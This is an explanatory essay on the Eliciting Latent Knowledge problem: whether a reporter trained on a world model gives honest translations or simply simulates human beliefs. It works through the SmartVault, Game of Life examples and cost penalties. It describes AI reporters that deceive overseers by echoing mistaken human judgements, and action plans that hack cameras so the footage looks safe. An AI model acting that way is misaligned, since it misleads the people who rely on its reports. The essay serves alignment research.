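# The cost of translating an AI system's world model into human concepts

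## Two ways to answer a question about a learned world model

A machine-learning system that forecasts some part of the world needs an internal model of it, with variables that stand for things and events and rules for how they change. An ontology is the set of basic concepts or variables that a person or system uses to model the world. Training rewards the system for accurate forecasts, whatever concepts it uses, so its ontology can differ from a human one even when its forecasts are excellent. A person who wants to learn something from the model then needs a translation. The cost of translation may rise as the two ontologies diverge. How steeply it rises matters because the system can avoid translating by predicting what a person would say and giving that answer, mistakes included.

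The problem predates today's language models. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considered an artificial agent that has adopted a new model of the world but whose goals still refer to the old one. The paper proposed a function φ that maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The agent values a new state by applying its old goals to that distribution. φ has to depend on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) call this the first write-up of the problem they know of. Their own report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making advanced AI safe, recasts the problem for neural networks and replaces goals with questions. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a system to report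 what it knows when people cannot check the answer. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond with a camera and many other sensors and actuators. People do not know how to operate all the actuators, so an AI system does it. The system relies on a predictor, a trained model that forecasts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. The system searches through many action sequences, scores each by how good its forecast footage would look to a person, and carries out the one that scores best.

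Some of those sequences keep the diamond on its pedestal. Others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast footage looks just as good. Extra cameras may help for a while, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan could defeat them too, and the report's goal is a method that works even in the worst case. A possible starting point is the predictor itself, which could not correctly forecast what a hacked camera will show unless something in its internal state tracked the hacking. "Knowledge" here roughly means information inside the model that helps it forecast well.

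To get this information, people add a reporter, a second component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers human questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on easy scenes, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is crude enough for people to spot. They hope the reporter will keep answering truthfully when the scenes become too complicated for anyone to judge.

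Whether it does depends on which function the training has found. To make the possibilities concrete, the report assumes that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. Given the first part of the footage and the planned actions, the predictor computes probabilities for everything else in its net, from the voltage on a wire to the location of the diamond, and then for the rest of the footage. A person watching the whole video makes a similar inference in a different net. Real predictors are messier, but Christiano and colleagues argue that it would be odd for a method to work on messy predictors and fail on a tidy one, and they expect messiness to make honest reporting harder if anything.

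This setting has two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator. The direct translator computes the value of each human variable from the predictor's variables and answers from those values. The human simulator takes only the actions and the real and predicted footage, and runs human inference on them. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes it as a map that translates the observations correctly, then uses inference in the human's net to fill in whatever lies behind them. The direct translator therefore reports what a person ought to believe given the predictor's inferences, while the human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video.

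The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares the two ways of answering by asking whether a diamond is still on its pedestal in two worlds that look identical on camera.

| What the camera shows | What has happened | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond on the pedestal | Diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond on the pedestal | Camera hacked, diamond stolen | Yes | No |

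Training cannot favor the direct translator over the human simulator, because people write the labels. When a person judges a scene correctly, both reporters give the answer on the label, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Adding more scenes of this kind doesn't change that. The reporters' answers can differ only when the person judges a scene wrongly, but then the label is wrong too. The human simulator repeats the mistake and matches the label, while the direct translator gets a higher loss for giving the true answer.

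Better-informed labels help only to a limited extent. Suppose the person who writes the label also operated the vault and knows which trick they used. Of a hundred software flaws that people could think of, the operator considers a few and exploits one, while an observer checks a few others and notices nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now makes errors in training. A reporter that imitates someone who checks all hundred flaws avoids these errors but would still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no human knows. Christiano and colleagues therefore extend the term "human simulator" to cover the best inference available within the best model that people could understand.

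### Translating a grid of positions

In their example of an honest translation, the predictor has one variable for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies that position. The human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator loops over the positions to find the diamond, checks which of the human's options its coordinates fall under, and sets the human variable to that option.

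In a numerical example, the vault runs from 0 to 10 along each axis and the diamond sits at (2, 3, 1). The loop finds it there and returns "inside the SmartVault". A thief then fits a false picture over the lens and carries the diamond to (40, 3, 1). The loop now returns a location outside the vault, because it doesn't use the footage. A human simulator does use the footage, which hasn't changed, so it still answers "inside". The option "inside a robber's pack" takes slightly more work because a pack moves, so the translator must find the positions that make up the pack before checking whether the diamond is among them.

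The right translation is obvious here, but in general Christiano and colleagues cannot say precisely what the translating functions should be, or even why they should exist. Their intuition is that both models predict well because each corresponds somehow to the same reality, so a translation would go from the predictor's variables to reality and then to the human's variables. This leaves a good deal undefined, so they keep the problem manageable by asking only about things that are already meaningful to people and would have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood what had happened.

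Even with this restriction, the requirement is demanding, as in the case of a chair. A predictor might describe the world as constantly changing fields, with no variable for a lasting object. If asked whether this is the chair someone sat in a minute ago, the answer should still be "yes" if the chair has simply stood there. If somebody has swapped in a careful replica, it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Disease is less clear-cut. Suppose people attribute an illness to miasma, the bad air of pre-modern medicine, while the predictor represents viruses. The human concept is too loose for most statements about it to be plainly true or false, and the report would not count a wrong answer as a compelling failure.

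### How the concepts can differ

Ontology mismatch is the degree to which the predictor's concepts fail to correspond simply to human ones. Good forecasts do not rule it out, because two models can make identical predictions with quite different internal variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from this possibility and proves when one model's concepts must be recoverable from the other's.

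Christiano and colleagues attribute the danger of mismatch to a difference between two ways of acquiring knowledge. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks through many small adjustments, keeps whatever improves the predictions. Scientists extend their picture of the world through changes that people understand. Either may be the easier way to acquire a given piece of knowledge. In their example, a model that predicts a protein's shape could plausibly be much easier to train than one that can also explain why the protein folds that way.

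In the textbook form of mismatch, the predictor uses a more fundamental physics than people do. For example, people may think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while the predictor models atoms, or people may use the standard model of particle physics while the predictor models vibrating strings. The position grid is a mild case. The report draws many of its simplified examples from this kind of mismatch, but considers it not very likely and expects it to be comparatively easy to handle if it did occur. This is because scientists are unusually good at tracking how new structures give rise to old ones, and a suitable penalty on the wrong translations should make the right one relatively easy to pick out.

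A predictor could also use higher-level concepts that people lack. It might make long-range forecasts of a society using principles about memes and sociology that don't refer to what any individual wants or believes. Someone could in principle work down from these to individual people, and the system should be good at predicting what individuals will say. A human simulator needs the same skill, so the system might answer a question about a person's beliefs by predicting what people would say about those beliefs, without using the real correspondence between its world model and the human one.

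The report's main concern, by a wide margin, is messy structure that fits no human description. A model might mix heuristics about how to think with beliefs about the world, or rely on correlations that capture real regularities without any hierarchy of parts and wholes. As partial support, the report cites the large language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some of the internal computations but not a great many others. This is weak evidence, since a computation that nobody has yet explained may still have a short explanation. The report acknowledges this and treats as plausible the optimistic view that these models mostly use human concepts which people have yet to locate. It claims only that nobody knew enough to be confident in that view.

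### Measuring the cost of translation

Translation cost measures what the direct translator needs, commonly in description length, computation or labelled data. Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a function or model. For a direct translator, this means the bits needed to define each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables, given the predictor. Computation is the work the translator does to answer a question. Labelled data is the number of questions with human answers needed for training to produce the direct translator.

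The amount of computation a translator does and the length of its description can grow at very different rates. If the position grid has a thousand steps along each axis, the loop has a billion positions to visit. If the grid is ten times finer in every direction, there are a trillion. The translator then does a thousand times more computation, but its description hardly changes, because the same few lines run over a larger range. With other concepts the description would have to grow, for instance if the predictor had no entry for "diamond" and the translator had to specify which arrangements of atoms count as one.

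A function with a longer description can take more data to learn. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so picking out one function from all those that take n bits to write can require n labels or more, unless training already favours the right one. Christiano and colleagues expect that an honest reporter "may require a lot of data", since the hardest cases are those in which it is complex relative to the predictor. A larger dataset also needs a lower error rate. If 10,000 examples are enough, people can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. To collect a billion examples without a mistake, they would need an error rate of around one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues think this might be achievable, partly because labellers can skip any question they are unsure about.

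### What the translator has to beat

These computational requirements matter for two comparisons. The first is between the direct translator and the predictor, and it shows whether honest answers are practical to obtain. Christiano and colleagues call a solution competitive if it takes only a little more computation than training the "unaligned benchmark", the system that someone would build if they ignored the problem, and if the result runs in similar time. They insist on this because a developer who needed several times as much computation to get honest answers would have a strong reason to do without them.

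The second comparison, between the direct translator and the human simulator, decides which of them training selects. A common way to steer training is to add a penalty for cost, so that it minimises

loss + λ × cost,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and cost may be length or running time. With perfect labels the two reporters have equal loss, and the cheaper one wins. If labelling errors give the direct translator an extra loss of e, it has to be cheaper by more than e/λ.

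The human simulator's complexity depends on how people model the world. It needs that human model, a procedure for inference in it, and a way to extract the footage from the predictor. The reporter may be able to reuse some of this from the predictor, since a predictor trained on scenes with people in them already contains a model of people. The direct translator doesn't need the human model, only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms. This should make it shorter than the human simulator when the human and predictor ontologies are close. As the ontologies diverge, the definitions get longer, and according to the report there is no obvious upper limit on their length.

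A translator can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a predictor takes 10¹² bits, a direct translator 10¹⁰ and a human simulator 10⁹. Honest answers would add only one per cent to the size of the system, but a penalty on length would still select the simulator, which is ten times shorter than the translator. If the predictor instead took 10⁸ bits and the translator 5 × 10⁸, training would select the translator because it is shorter than the simulator, even though it is five times the size of the predictor. Finding a compact translation of a network's concepts therefore shows that honest answers would add little to the system's size, but it does not show that training will arrive at that translation.

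The more hopeful view is the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) presents it as an empirical claim that many kinds of learner converge on approximately the same high-level concepts, largely the ones people use. If that is right, the predictor's concepts stay close to human ones even as it becomes more capable, and the direct translator can still do better in both comparisons because it has little translating to do.

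## Thought experiments on the length of an honest translator

A penalty on length at first seems to favour honesty, because the human simulator has to contain the whole human model while the direct translator needs only definitions. The human model includes, for example, the assumptions that objects stay put unless something moves them and that a working camera shows what is in front of it. The direct translator can leave out how the diamond, the robber and the camera behave and affect one another, because the predictor has already computed this.

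Standard training techniques could supply such a penalty. Weight decay pulls a network's parameters towards zero, and early stopping ends training before they have moved far from their starting values. Christiano and colleagues also suggest increasing the honest reporter's advantage by training a separate reporter for each narrow kind of question, such as where the diamonds are, or even for one fixed question. A direct translator for that question has to define only a few concepts, while the human simulator still needs the whole human model because almost anything in the footage could affect the answer. Even one trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful, because people could then train a general reporter to agree with it.

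### Why imitation could become the shorter program

The objection to the penalty is that the translator's definitions may keep getting longer as the predictor grows, while the human model stays the same length. If they do, imitation is shorter beyond some predictor size, and the penalty selects imitation. Narrowing the questions shortens the translator at every size, but the translator still grows with the predictor, so this only delays the problem until the predictor is larger.

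Christiano and colleagues consider an honest translator that reports how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, the translator may need only a short rule for which bodies are people. If the predictor represents molecules, the translator must also define which collections of molecules make up a body. Atoms would add another layer of definitions, and fields another. They call the example unrealistic and accept that the layers can't continue indefinitely, because the physical world has finite complexity. But they think that other kinds of mismatch could also lengthen the translation, and that it may already be long for existing networks. Their worst-case standard requires only that such a case be plausible.

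Adding more variables of the same kind barely lengthens the definitions, as with the finer position grid. The argument holds only if the predictor's variables become less like human ones as the predictor improves, which would contradict the natural abstraction hypothesis.

### How the argument developed

Christiano had reached a version of this argument earlier in 2021. He first worried about a predictor that already contains a good model of people, because imitation would then add little to the program's length. He then noticed that imitation might be the shorter program even if prediction didn't otherwise require a model of people. To compare the two, he wrote the honest system's translation as a correspondence c between states of the AI's world model and states of the human's. The imitating system doesn't need c, but it needs the human's expectations about the world and a rule for what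 a person would observe in each possible state.

It wasn't obvious whether the correspondence c takes longer to specify than a human world model. Together with the AI's world model, c implies most of a human world model, because translating each state the AI predicts gives a forecast in human terms. Specifying c could therefore be an indirect way of specifying what people believe. Christiano suspected it would be a wasteful one, since people may have arrived at their world model by looking for simple models that predict well, and nothing similar makes c simple. He called the whole argument shaky, said c might be simple after all, and wanted to check the argument on specific examples.

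*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* (2021) came out of a week's work with Christiano on one such example. The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and all other cells die or stay dead. In this version, the grid is the real world. People watch a region of 10¹⁰ by 10¹⁰ cells through a camera that takes one frame every 10⁸ steps. Each frame records only the number of live cells in each block of 10⁷ by 10⁷, which gives an image of 1,000 by 1,000 counts.

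People form three concepts from these counts: still life, which doesn't change; soup, which changes unpredictably; and gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally. Suppose they build a thick wall of still life to protect something. An adversary could convert part of the wall into soup that regulates its own cell count, so that the camera's count stays the same. A predictor that models every cell would detect the change, but people who saw only the counts would think the wall was intact.

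*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* gives a simple reason to expect imitation. The system has to learn how the board works to predict it, and it has to learn the human model because the questions are about soup and gliders. Once it has both, giving the answer a human would infer from the camera takes very few extra bits. This argument assumes that every reporter must contain the human model, but a direct translator could need only definitions of the human concepts. The later ARC report replaced this argument with a direct comparison of the two reporters' lengths.

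### Objects made of cells

In the report's version, people again see only cell counts, this time for blocks of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. The predictor starts with a probability for every history of the board that obeys the rules. It discards the histories that don't match the counts so far, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and uses the remaining histories to predict future counts. No computer could list all these histories, but defining the predictor this way shows what each reporter has to work with.

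People have no concept of a cell pattern. They explain the counts with seven types of object, each with a size, a typical behaviour and a typical origin.

| Object | Size | Behaviour | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Two objects collide |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active decays into it on 5% of steps |
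| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active decays into it on 3% of steps |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers between these sizes | Active decays into it on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally at speed 1 | Active emits it on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves along a row or column at speed 2 | Active emits it on 0.1% of steps |

Active and Stable are catch-all categories for anything people can't identify more precisely. The others correspond to exact patterns of cells. For example, D is the glider, and a row of three live cells behaves like B. The two end cells have only one live neighbour each, so they die. The middle cell has two and survives, while the cells directly above and below it have three and come to life. The row becomes a column, then a row again one step later.

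Every question is about the probability that a given object is at a given place at a given time. The direct translator looks up the cell pattern for the object, then adds up the probabilities of the predictor's remaining histories in which that pattern is at that place and time. The human simulator converts each of the same histories into the counts people would see and works out the probability that a person who saw those counts would give to the object being there. It then averages the results, weighting each by the probability of its history.

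In the self-regulating wall example, a direct translator and a human simulator can give different answers. Suppose the predictor assigns 70% probability to histories in which the wall is still and 30% to histories in which it has become soup with a constant count. A direct translator with a definition of still life answers 70%. The counts are the same in all these histories, so if a person seeing them would be 99% sure that the wall was still, the human simulator answers 99%.

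To compare the lengths of the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues assume that most of the code in both is short, except for the direct translator's list of patterns and the human simulator's rules for how objects behave. They then imagine that people recognise objects with more and more cells, such as ever larger spaceships (patterns that travel across the board). The translator must store every cell of each pattern, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The rules for how the objects behave grow more slowly. With large enough objects, the list of patterns could be longer than the whole human model.

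They make a parallel argument about running time. Checking for a pattern means checking each of its cells, while human inference works on counts, which they assume become coarser as objects get larger. Running times are harder to compare in general, because a direct translator may be able to reuse inference that the predictor has already done.

### An illustrative crossing point

The report gives no numbers for these lengths, so the following ones are invented to show how the argument works. Suppose each of the five objects from A to E fits in a square of n cells. The translator needs one bit per cell to record which cells are alive, plus 500 bits for everything else. The human simulator needs 20,000 bits for its rules and its inference procedure. It also stores four numbers for each object, such as size and speed, and each number takes log₂ n bits. Then, in bits:

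direct translator = 500 + 5n

human simulator = 20,000 + 20 log₂ n

| Cells per object (n) | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 625 | 20,093 |
| 1,000 | 5,500 | 20,199 |
| 4,000 | 20,500 | 20,239 |
| 10,000 | 50,500 | 20,266 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,500 | 20,399 |

The lines cross at about 3,950 cells, roughly a 63-by-63 square. The translator is far shorter for the glider-sized objects in the report's table. A separate reporter for questions about a single object would store only one pattern, which would move the crossing to about 19,800 cells.

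Changing the invented numbers moves the crossing but doesn't remove it, as long as one length grows in proportion to n and the other grows more slowly. In a real network, the crossing could come very late. Christiano and colleagues give a deliberate caricature in which a method works for a tidy predictor with up to 10⁹ parameters, but might work for a messy one with up to 10¹², because most of the messy predictor's parameters wouldn't specify a single unified model of the world.

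### Whether the lengths really grow at these rates

Both growth rates are assumptions. The human model grows slowly in this example because people's concepts stay coarse. Any two objects that collide become Active, whatever they consist of. But a spaceship of a million cells could react in many ways depending on where it was hit, and people who cared about the difference would need more rules. The strongest form of the human simulator uses the best model that people could come to understand, so it gets longer as they learn more. The translator then becomes longer than the simulator only if the predictor's concepts diverge from human ones faster than people can learn to understand them.

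Christiano considered making a human simulator longer on purpose by having AI assistants build increasingly ingenious sensors. The simulator would need to model all of them to work out what people would conclude from the readings. He doubted this would work indefinitely, because even a very capable assistant might do little more than build smaller cameras, and a simulator might find a short way to summarise what the assistants do without modelling each device.

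The translator's linear growth is easier to question, because a pattern doesn't have to be stored cell by cell. If a pattern of a million cells consists of a tile of 100 cells repeated in 100 rows and 100 columns, the translator can store the tile in 100 bits and the row and column counts in about 14. With five objects like this, the translator in the example above would take about 1,070 bits instead of five million, well below the simulator's 20,399.

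Most patterns have no description much shorter than a list of their cells. There are far fewer short descriptions than patterns, so fewer than one in 100,000 of all possible patterns can have a description even 20 bits shorter than the list. But people name patterns that turn up repeatedly or that someone has built, and both kinds are likely to have some regularity.

This problem is more serious given the report's own table of objects, in which Active emits E on 0.1% of steps. If Active emits at most one object per step, no more than 1,000 kinds of object can be that common. A translator could therefore identify E with a short program that runs the board and lists the most common products, plus about ten bits for E's place in the list. This works however many cells E has, so any large pattern that a simple process regularly produces has a short description.

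Finding the pattern this way would take an enormous amount of computation, and ordinary training might never discover such a program. The Game of Life example is therefore a stronger argument against reporters that store their definitions than against every possible short translator. It shows that a translation can be perfectly clear and still be long when written out, but it doesn't settle whether the concepts people ask about would have translations that long.

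### A translator bounded by the predictor

After the report came out, the alignment researcher Abram Demski objected that ELK is intractable if the correct translation can be arbitrarily complex. Christiano replied that he had meant only that the reporter can become arbitrarily complex as the predictor does, and that it wasn't clear that the reporter can become arbitrarily more complex than the predictor. If the reporter's complexity were always 0.1% of the predictor's, it would still grow without limit as the predictor grew, but an honest reporter would never add more than 0.1% to the predictor's complexity.

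Christiano also gave a reason to hope for such a bound, though he hasn't proved it. If knowledge means information that the predictor uses to forecast well, it must play a part in the predictor's computation. A translator might therefore need no more than the relevant part of the predictor, plus an amount that depends only on the human model.

Such a bound would keep the honest translator small relative to the predictor, but training could still select a human simulator instead. Suppose the simulator takes 10⁹ bits and the translator is always 0.1% of the predictor's length. If the predictor has 10¹¹ bits, the translator has 10⁸ and is shorter than the simulator. If the predictor grows to 10¹³ bits, the translator has 10¹⁰, ten times the simulator's length. Training with a penalty on length would then reject the translator, even though it still adds only 0.1% to the system.

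Christiano and Demski were discussing computation, and the bound looks safe for the Game of Life when it is applied to computation. The predictor updates every cell at every step, so checking the cells of one pattern adds little work. The bound may not hold for length, because the rules of the game fit in a few lines, while a list of large patterns could run to millions of bits. Unless the patterns have a shorter description, the translator may be longer than the predictor and the human model combined. Christiano and colleagues consider the worst cases to be those where identifying the human concepts takes more complexity than the predictor itself, because a reporter with that much freedom can invent the structure people are looking for.

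### Using the translation to describe the predictor

Another way to count the bits is to include what a working translator implies about the predictor. Suppose a translator decides whether a diamond is in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. This test gives sensible answers only if those two variables have the right meaning, so anyone who knows that the translator works also knows something about the predictor. A human simulator only needs to find the footage, and it works with many more predictors.

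Suppose specifying a predictor takes 1,000 bits, but only eight predictors of that length work with a given reporter, meaning roughly that the reporter's answers look plausible to a person who sees the predictions. Once the reporter is known, three bits are enough to identify the right predictor, so the reporter saves 997 bits. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest adding to the penalty the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with. A direct translator that is 500 bits longer than the human simulator would then have the lower penalty if it saved over 500 bits more than the simulator.

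Christiano had worked through a larger example earlier in 2021. Suppose the world model takes N bits, the honest reporter takes 10,000 and the imitating reporter takes 1,000, where N is a trillion. Specified separately, the world model and honest reporter take N + 10,000 bits in total, while the world model and imitating reporter take N + 1,000. He proposed first specifying both reporters and half of the world model, leaving out the facts about how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. The rest of the world model then has to make the two reporters agree on a carefully labelled set of questions. If only one in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible models of people would use language correctly, this condition saves 10,000 bits, so the second half takes N/2 − 10,000. The total is N + 1,000 bits, the same as for the imitating reporter.

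At best, then, the honest reporter saves as much description length as it adds. Christiano thought the method could remove the advantage of imitation but couldn't create an advantage for honesty. The method also makes training a harder search, because each choice in the first stage has to account for how many ways there are to complete the second.

The saving can't exceed the length of the predictor. If a predictor takes 1,000 bits and the translator is 5,000 bits longer than the simulator, the saving can't make up the difference. A dishonest reporter can also get the saving by storing a copy of the predictor and giving nonsense answers whenever it is attached to a different one. The copy takes few bits if the predictor is short. The Game of Life has very short rules and a very large number of cells, so it is a counterexample to this method as well as to the plain length penalty.

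Christiano and colleagues consider the method more promising for what seems to be the typical case, in which the predictor is much more complex than the reporter. A trained neural network, with billions of separately adjusted parameters, looks closer to this case than to a predictor made of a few lines of rules. For short predictors, they suggest leaving part of the translator blank and filling it in by search. The translator might specify only that a diamond is some configuration of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle. A search would then find the configuration that fits. A few facts could be enough to pick out diamonds, whereas a human simulator has to include everything people believe about them.

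This saves length in the same way as identifying E by how often it appears. It is difficult to define the search so that it can't return the human simulator, which also fits what people believe about diamonds. In December 2022, ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* explored the related idea of locating a structure inside a model by searching for the "reason" for particular correlations in its output. If that worked, a translator might be able to specify the correlation that gliders produce and let the search find the cells.

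### When the predictor already models people

Most of these comparisons count a complete model of people toward the length of the human simulator. If the reporter can reuse the predictor's model of people, it needs to add only instructions for finding where the predictor computes what the human labeler will say. This is why imitation took only 1,000 bits in Christiano's example.

In the illustrative Game of Life calculation, reducing the simulator from about 20,000 bits to 1,000 moves the crossing from 3,950 cells per object to 100. The reduction could also change the trend as predictors become more capable. A more capable predictor will probably have a better model of people, which makes imitation easier or more accurate. If its other concepts also drift away from human ones, the direct translator gets longer at the same time.

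Christiano and colleagues nevertheless focus on a simulator that has its own model of people. Even if a reporter couldn't reuse the predictor's model of people, it could learn its own, and the resulting simulator could still be shorter than an honest translator. They also find this case simpler and more general, since it applies even to predictors that have nothing to do with people.

Christiano and colleagues doubt that including people in the predictor helps honesty, though they say the question isn't completely settled. A predictor that includes human psychology can't be as short as the rules of the Game of Life, so a translator would have more opportunity to save bits by helping to describe it. But both reporters fully determine how the people in the model answer questions, so both save the same number of bits on that part of the predictor. The direct translator would still have to make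 up for its extra length by saving bits on the rest of the predictor.

### Training the predictor to use human concepts

The other way to keep the translator short is to change the predictor. In one proposal put to ARC, training would reward a predictor according to how easily researchers could find familiar concepts inside it. A predictor with separate neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would score higher than one whose neurons matched nothing people recognised. If this succeeded, the predictor's ontology would stay close to the human one and the translator would stay short.

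Cotra and Xu argued that the most accurate predictor a given amount of computation can produce may be one whose concepts people can't follow. Requiring familiar concepts would then make the predictions worse, and a developer who dropped the requirement would have a better system. Changing the reporter adds much less computation than changing the predictor. If training the predictor takes 100 units of computation and training the reporter takes 10, doubling the reporter's share raises the total from 110 to 120, while doubling the predictor's raises it to 210.

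Christiano added that the reward itself would be hard to define. If it favoured neurons that researchers found interesting, training could produce neurons that looked interesting but played no role in the predictions. For the proposal to work in the worst case, someone would have to show that every predictor has a comprehensible counterpart with the same behaviour and similar complexity. The natural abstraction hypothesis would come close to providing this. If it is right, requiring human concepts should reduce performance only slightly, because the predictor would mostly use them anyway. The loss would be greatest for predictors that work best with unfamiliar concepts, which are also the ones that would otherwise need the longest translators. ARC's side acknowledged that the proposal might still work in practice if the loss of performance was small and developers agreed not to build the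 less comprehensible systems.

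## Thought experiments on the running time of an honest translator

A penalty on running time may favour a direct translator even where a penalty on length favours a human simulator. The predictor has already computed the diamond's location to forecast the footage, so a direct translator can look it up, while a human simulator has to infer it again from the footage. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising the reporter for the time it takes to answer, or limiting that time.

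### When looking things up is slow

At first, this penalty seems to fail for the same reason as the penalty on length. If the predictor's Bayes net has 10¹³ nodes, almost any question may require the translator to consult many of them. Suppose it consults every node and does ten operations on each, or 10¹⁴ operations per question. If inference in the human model takes 10¹² operations, however large the predictor is, the simulator is a hundred times faster. The Game of Life estimate of running times also suggested that the simulator would be faster.

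However, the simulator's running time may not stay constant. The strongest simulator does the best inference it can within the human model, and better inference takes longer. Running a Bayes net forwards is easy, because each variable can be sampled once its causes are known. Working backwards from footage to causes is harder, because many combinations of causes could have produced the same footage. Fifty hidden yes-or-no variables have about 10¹⁵ combinations, and each further variable doubles the number. Practical methods avoid listing them all, but no known method is fast for every net.

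Inference in the predictor's own net is also difficult, but the predictor has to do it anyway to make its forecast. A translator can reuse the results. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this saving could grow with the predictor, which would give honesty a lasting advantage.

### Questions that are hard for only one reporter

The simulator's slowness matters only if the training questions require difficult inference. If exact inference in the human model were fast enough, the simulator's running time would again be a constant, and with a large enough predictor, translation would take longer than simulation. Christiano and colleagues consider fast exact inference implausible because the real world contains inference problems whose difficulty grows exponentially.

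In their extreme example, the vault's operator writes a message, encrypts it and shows the camera only the ciphertext. Encrypting the message takes a moment, but recovering it without the key could take longer than anyone can wait. People can correctly label a question about the message because the operator knows what it says, but the simulator can't work out the answer in any reasonable time.

The direct translator can't answer either, because the predictor has seen only the ciphertext and has no decrypted message for the translator to look up. The predictor can forecast that the camera will keep showing the same string of letters without decrypting them. Both reporters have to guess, so neither is more accurate or faster. A question favours honesty only if the predictor has already worked out the answer to make its predictions, the answer is slow to work out from the footage, and the simulator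 has no faster way to avoid that work.

The figures below are invented to show how such questions would affect the penalty. The simulator takes 10¹² operations on an easy question and 10¹⁶ on a hard one, while the translator always takes 10¹⁴. A mixed reporter simulates people on easy questions and translates on hard ones, assuming it can tell them apart without extra computation. The table gives the average number of operations per question, in trillions.

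| Share of hard questions | Human simulator | Direct translator | Mixed reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 1% | 101 | 100 | 2 |
| 5% | 501 | 100 | 6 |
| 20% | 2,001 | 100 | 21 |

The translator starts to need less running time than the simulator when just under 1% of the questions are hard. But the mixed reporter needs less than the translator in every row, and it would still give wrong answers whenever a camera was hacked and the scene looked easy.

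Christiano and colleagues accept that complete honesty is unlikely to be the policy that takes the least computation. They would be satisfied with a penalty under which the best reporter at least contains a direct translator, because they think the hardest part is finding any task for which direct translation is the best solution. If people knew which shortcuts the reporter used alongside the translator, they could search for a translator that scored well when combined with those shortcuts, then keep only the translator.

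In general, nobody would know the shortcuts in advance. Christiano and colleagues suggest having people, with AI assistance, do the reporter's training task as well as they can while a learning process searches for information that helps them. That information might include both the translator and the shortcuts. People could then use the translator alone to give honest answers. They call it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that better penalties would make a typical dishonest reporter contain a translator. They still consider the running-time penalty much more promising than the earlier approaches, since they can't rule out a set of training questions that gives honesty a large enough advantage.

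### Charging for late results

The predictor forecasts the footage at the end of its computation. A human simulator needs that forecast, but a translator needs only the computation up to the point where the predictor has located the diamond. Christiano and colleagues propose letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's internal values to read, then penalizing it for all the computation that produced them. They also penalize the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest of the work without penalty.

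In one thought experiment, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and much later the screen rips. The translator can answer that the diamond is gone once the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the rip will be visible, because that determines what a person will believe. If the predictor's full computation takes 100 units and it reaches the theft after 60, the translator needs about 60 units, while the simulator needs 100 plus the computation for its own inference.

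This doesn't help if the predictor can establish what people will believe before it can establish what happens. Suppose a more careful robber tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. After 30 units the predictor has computed the tampering, so it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A dishonest reporter can answer "safe" at that point, in half the time the translator needs. More generally, it can stop as soon as it finds a good argument either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If this saves time on the training questions, the penalty will favour the dishonest reporter.

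The Alignment Research Center ran the ELK prize contest in January and February 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, across 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions. Several entrants tried restricting what the reporter could read. One idea was to give the reporter a small, fixed set of the predictor's values for each question. But a predictor might store its beliefs as a list of sentences in an internal language, in whatever order it formed them, so the fact about the diamond would have no fixed location. If the reporter could search for the right location, the careful robber would again be a problem.

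Another group of entries proposed compressing the predictor's state so that it kept enough information to answer human questions but not enough to reconstruct the footage. In principle, the shortest such summary records only what a human simulator would conclude, so it repeats the simulator's mistakes. The most direct way to find that summary is to list every possible world, which would take far too long. The Alignment Research Center wasn't sure that a faster method existed, and thought this proposal made a dishonest reporter's job harder. It expected the best compressor in practice to translate some parts of the state and imitate people for others.

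### Checking answers against one another

A human simulator tries to give a convincing answer about each scene separately, so people could look for inconsistencies by comparing its answers across many scenes. For example, two scenes might have almost identical actions and footage, but tampering is obvious in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that scene, it may be reporting only what people could see for themselves.

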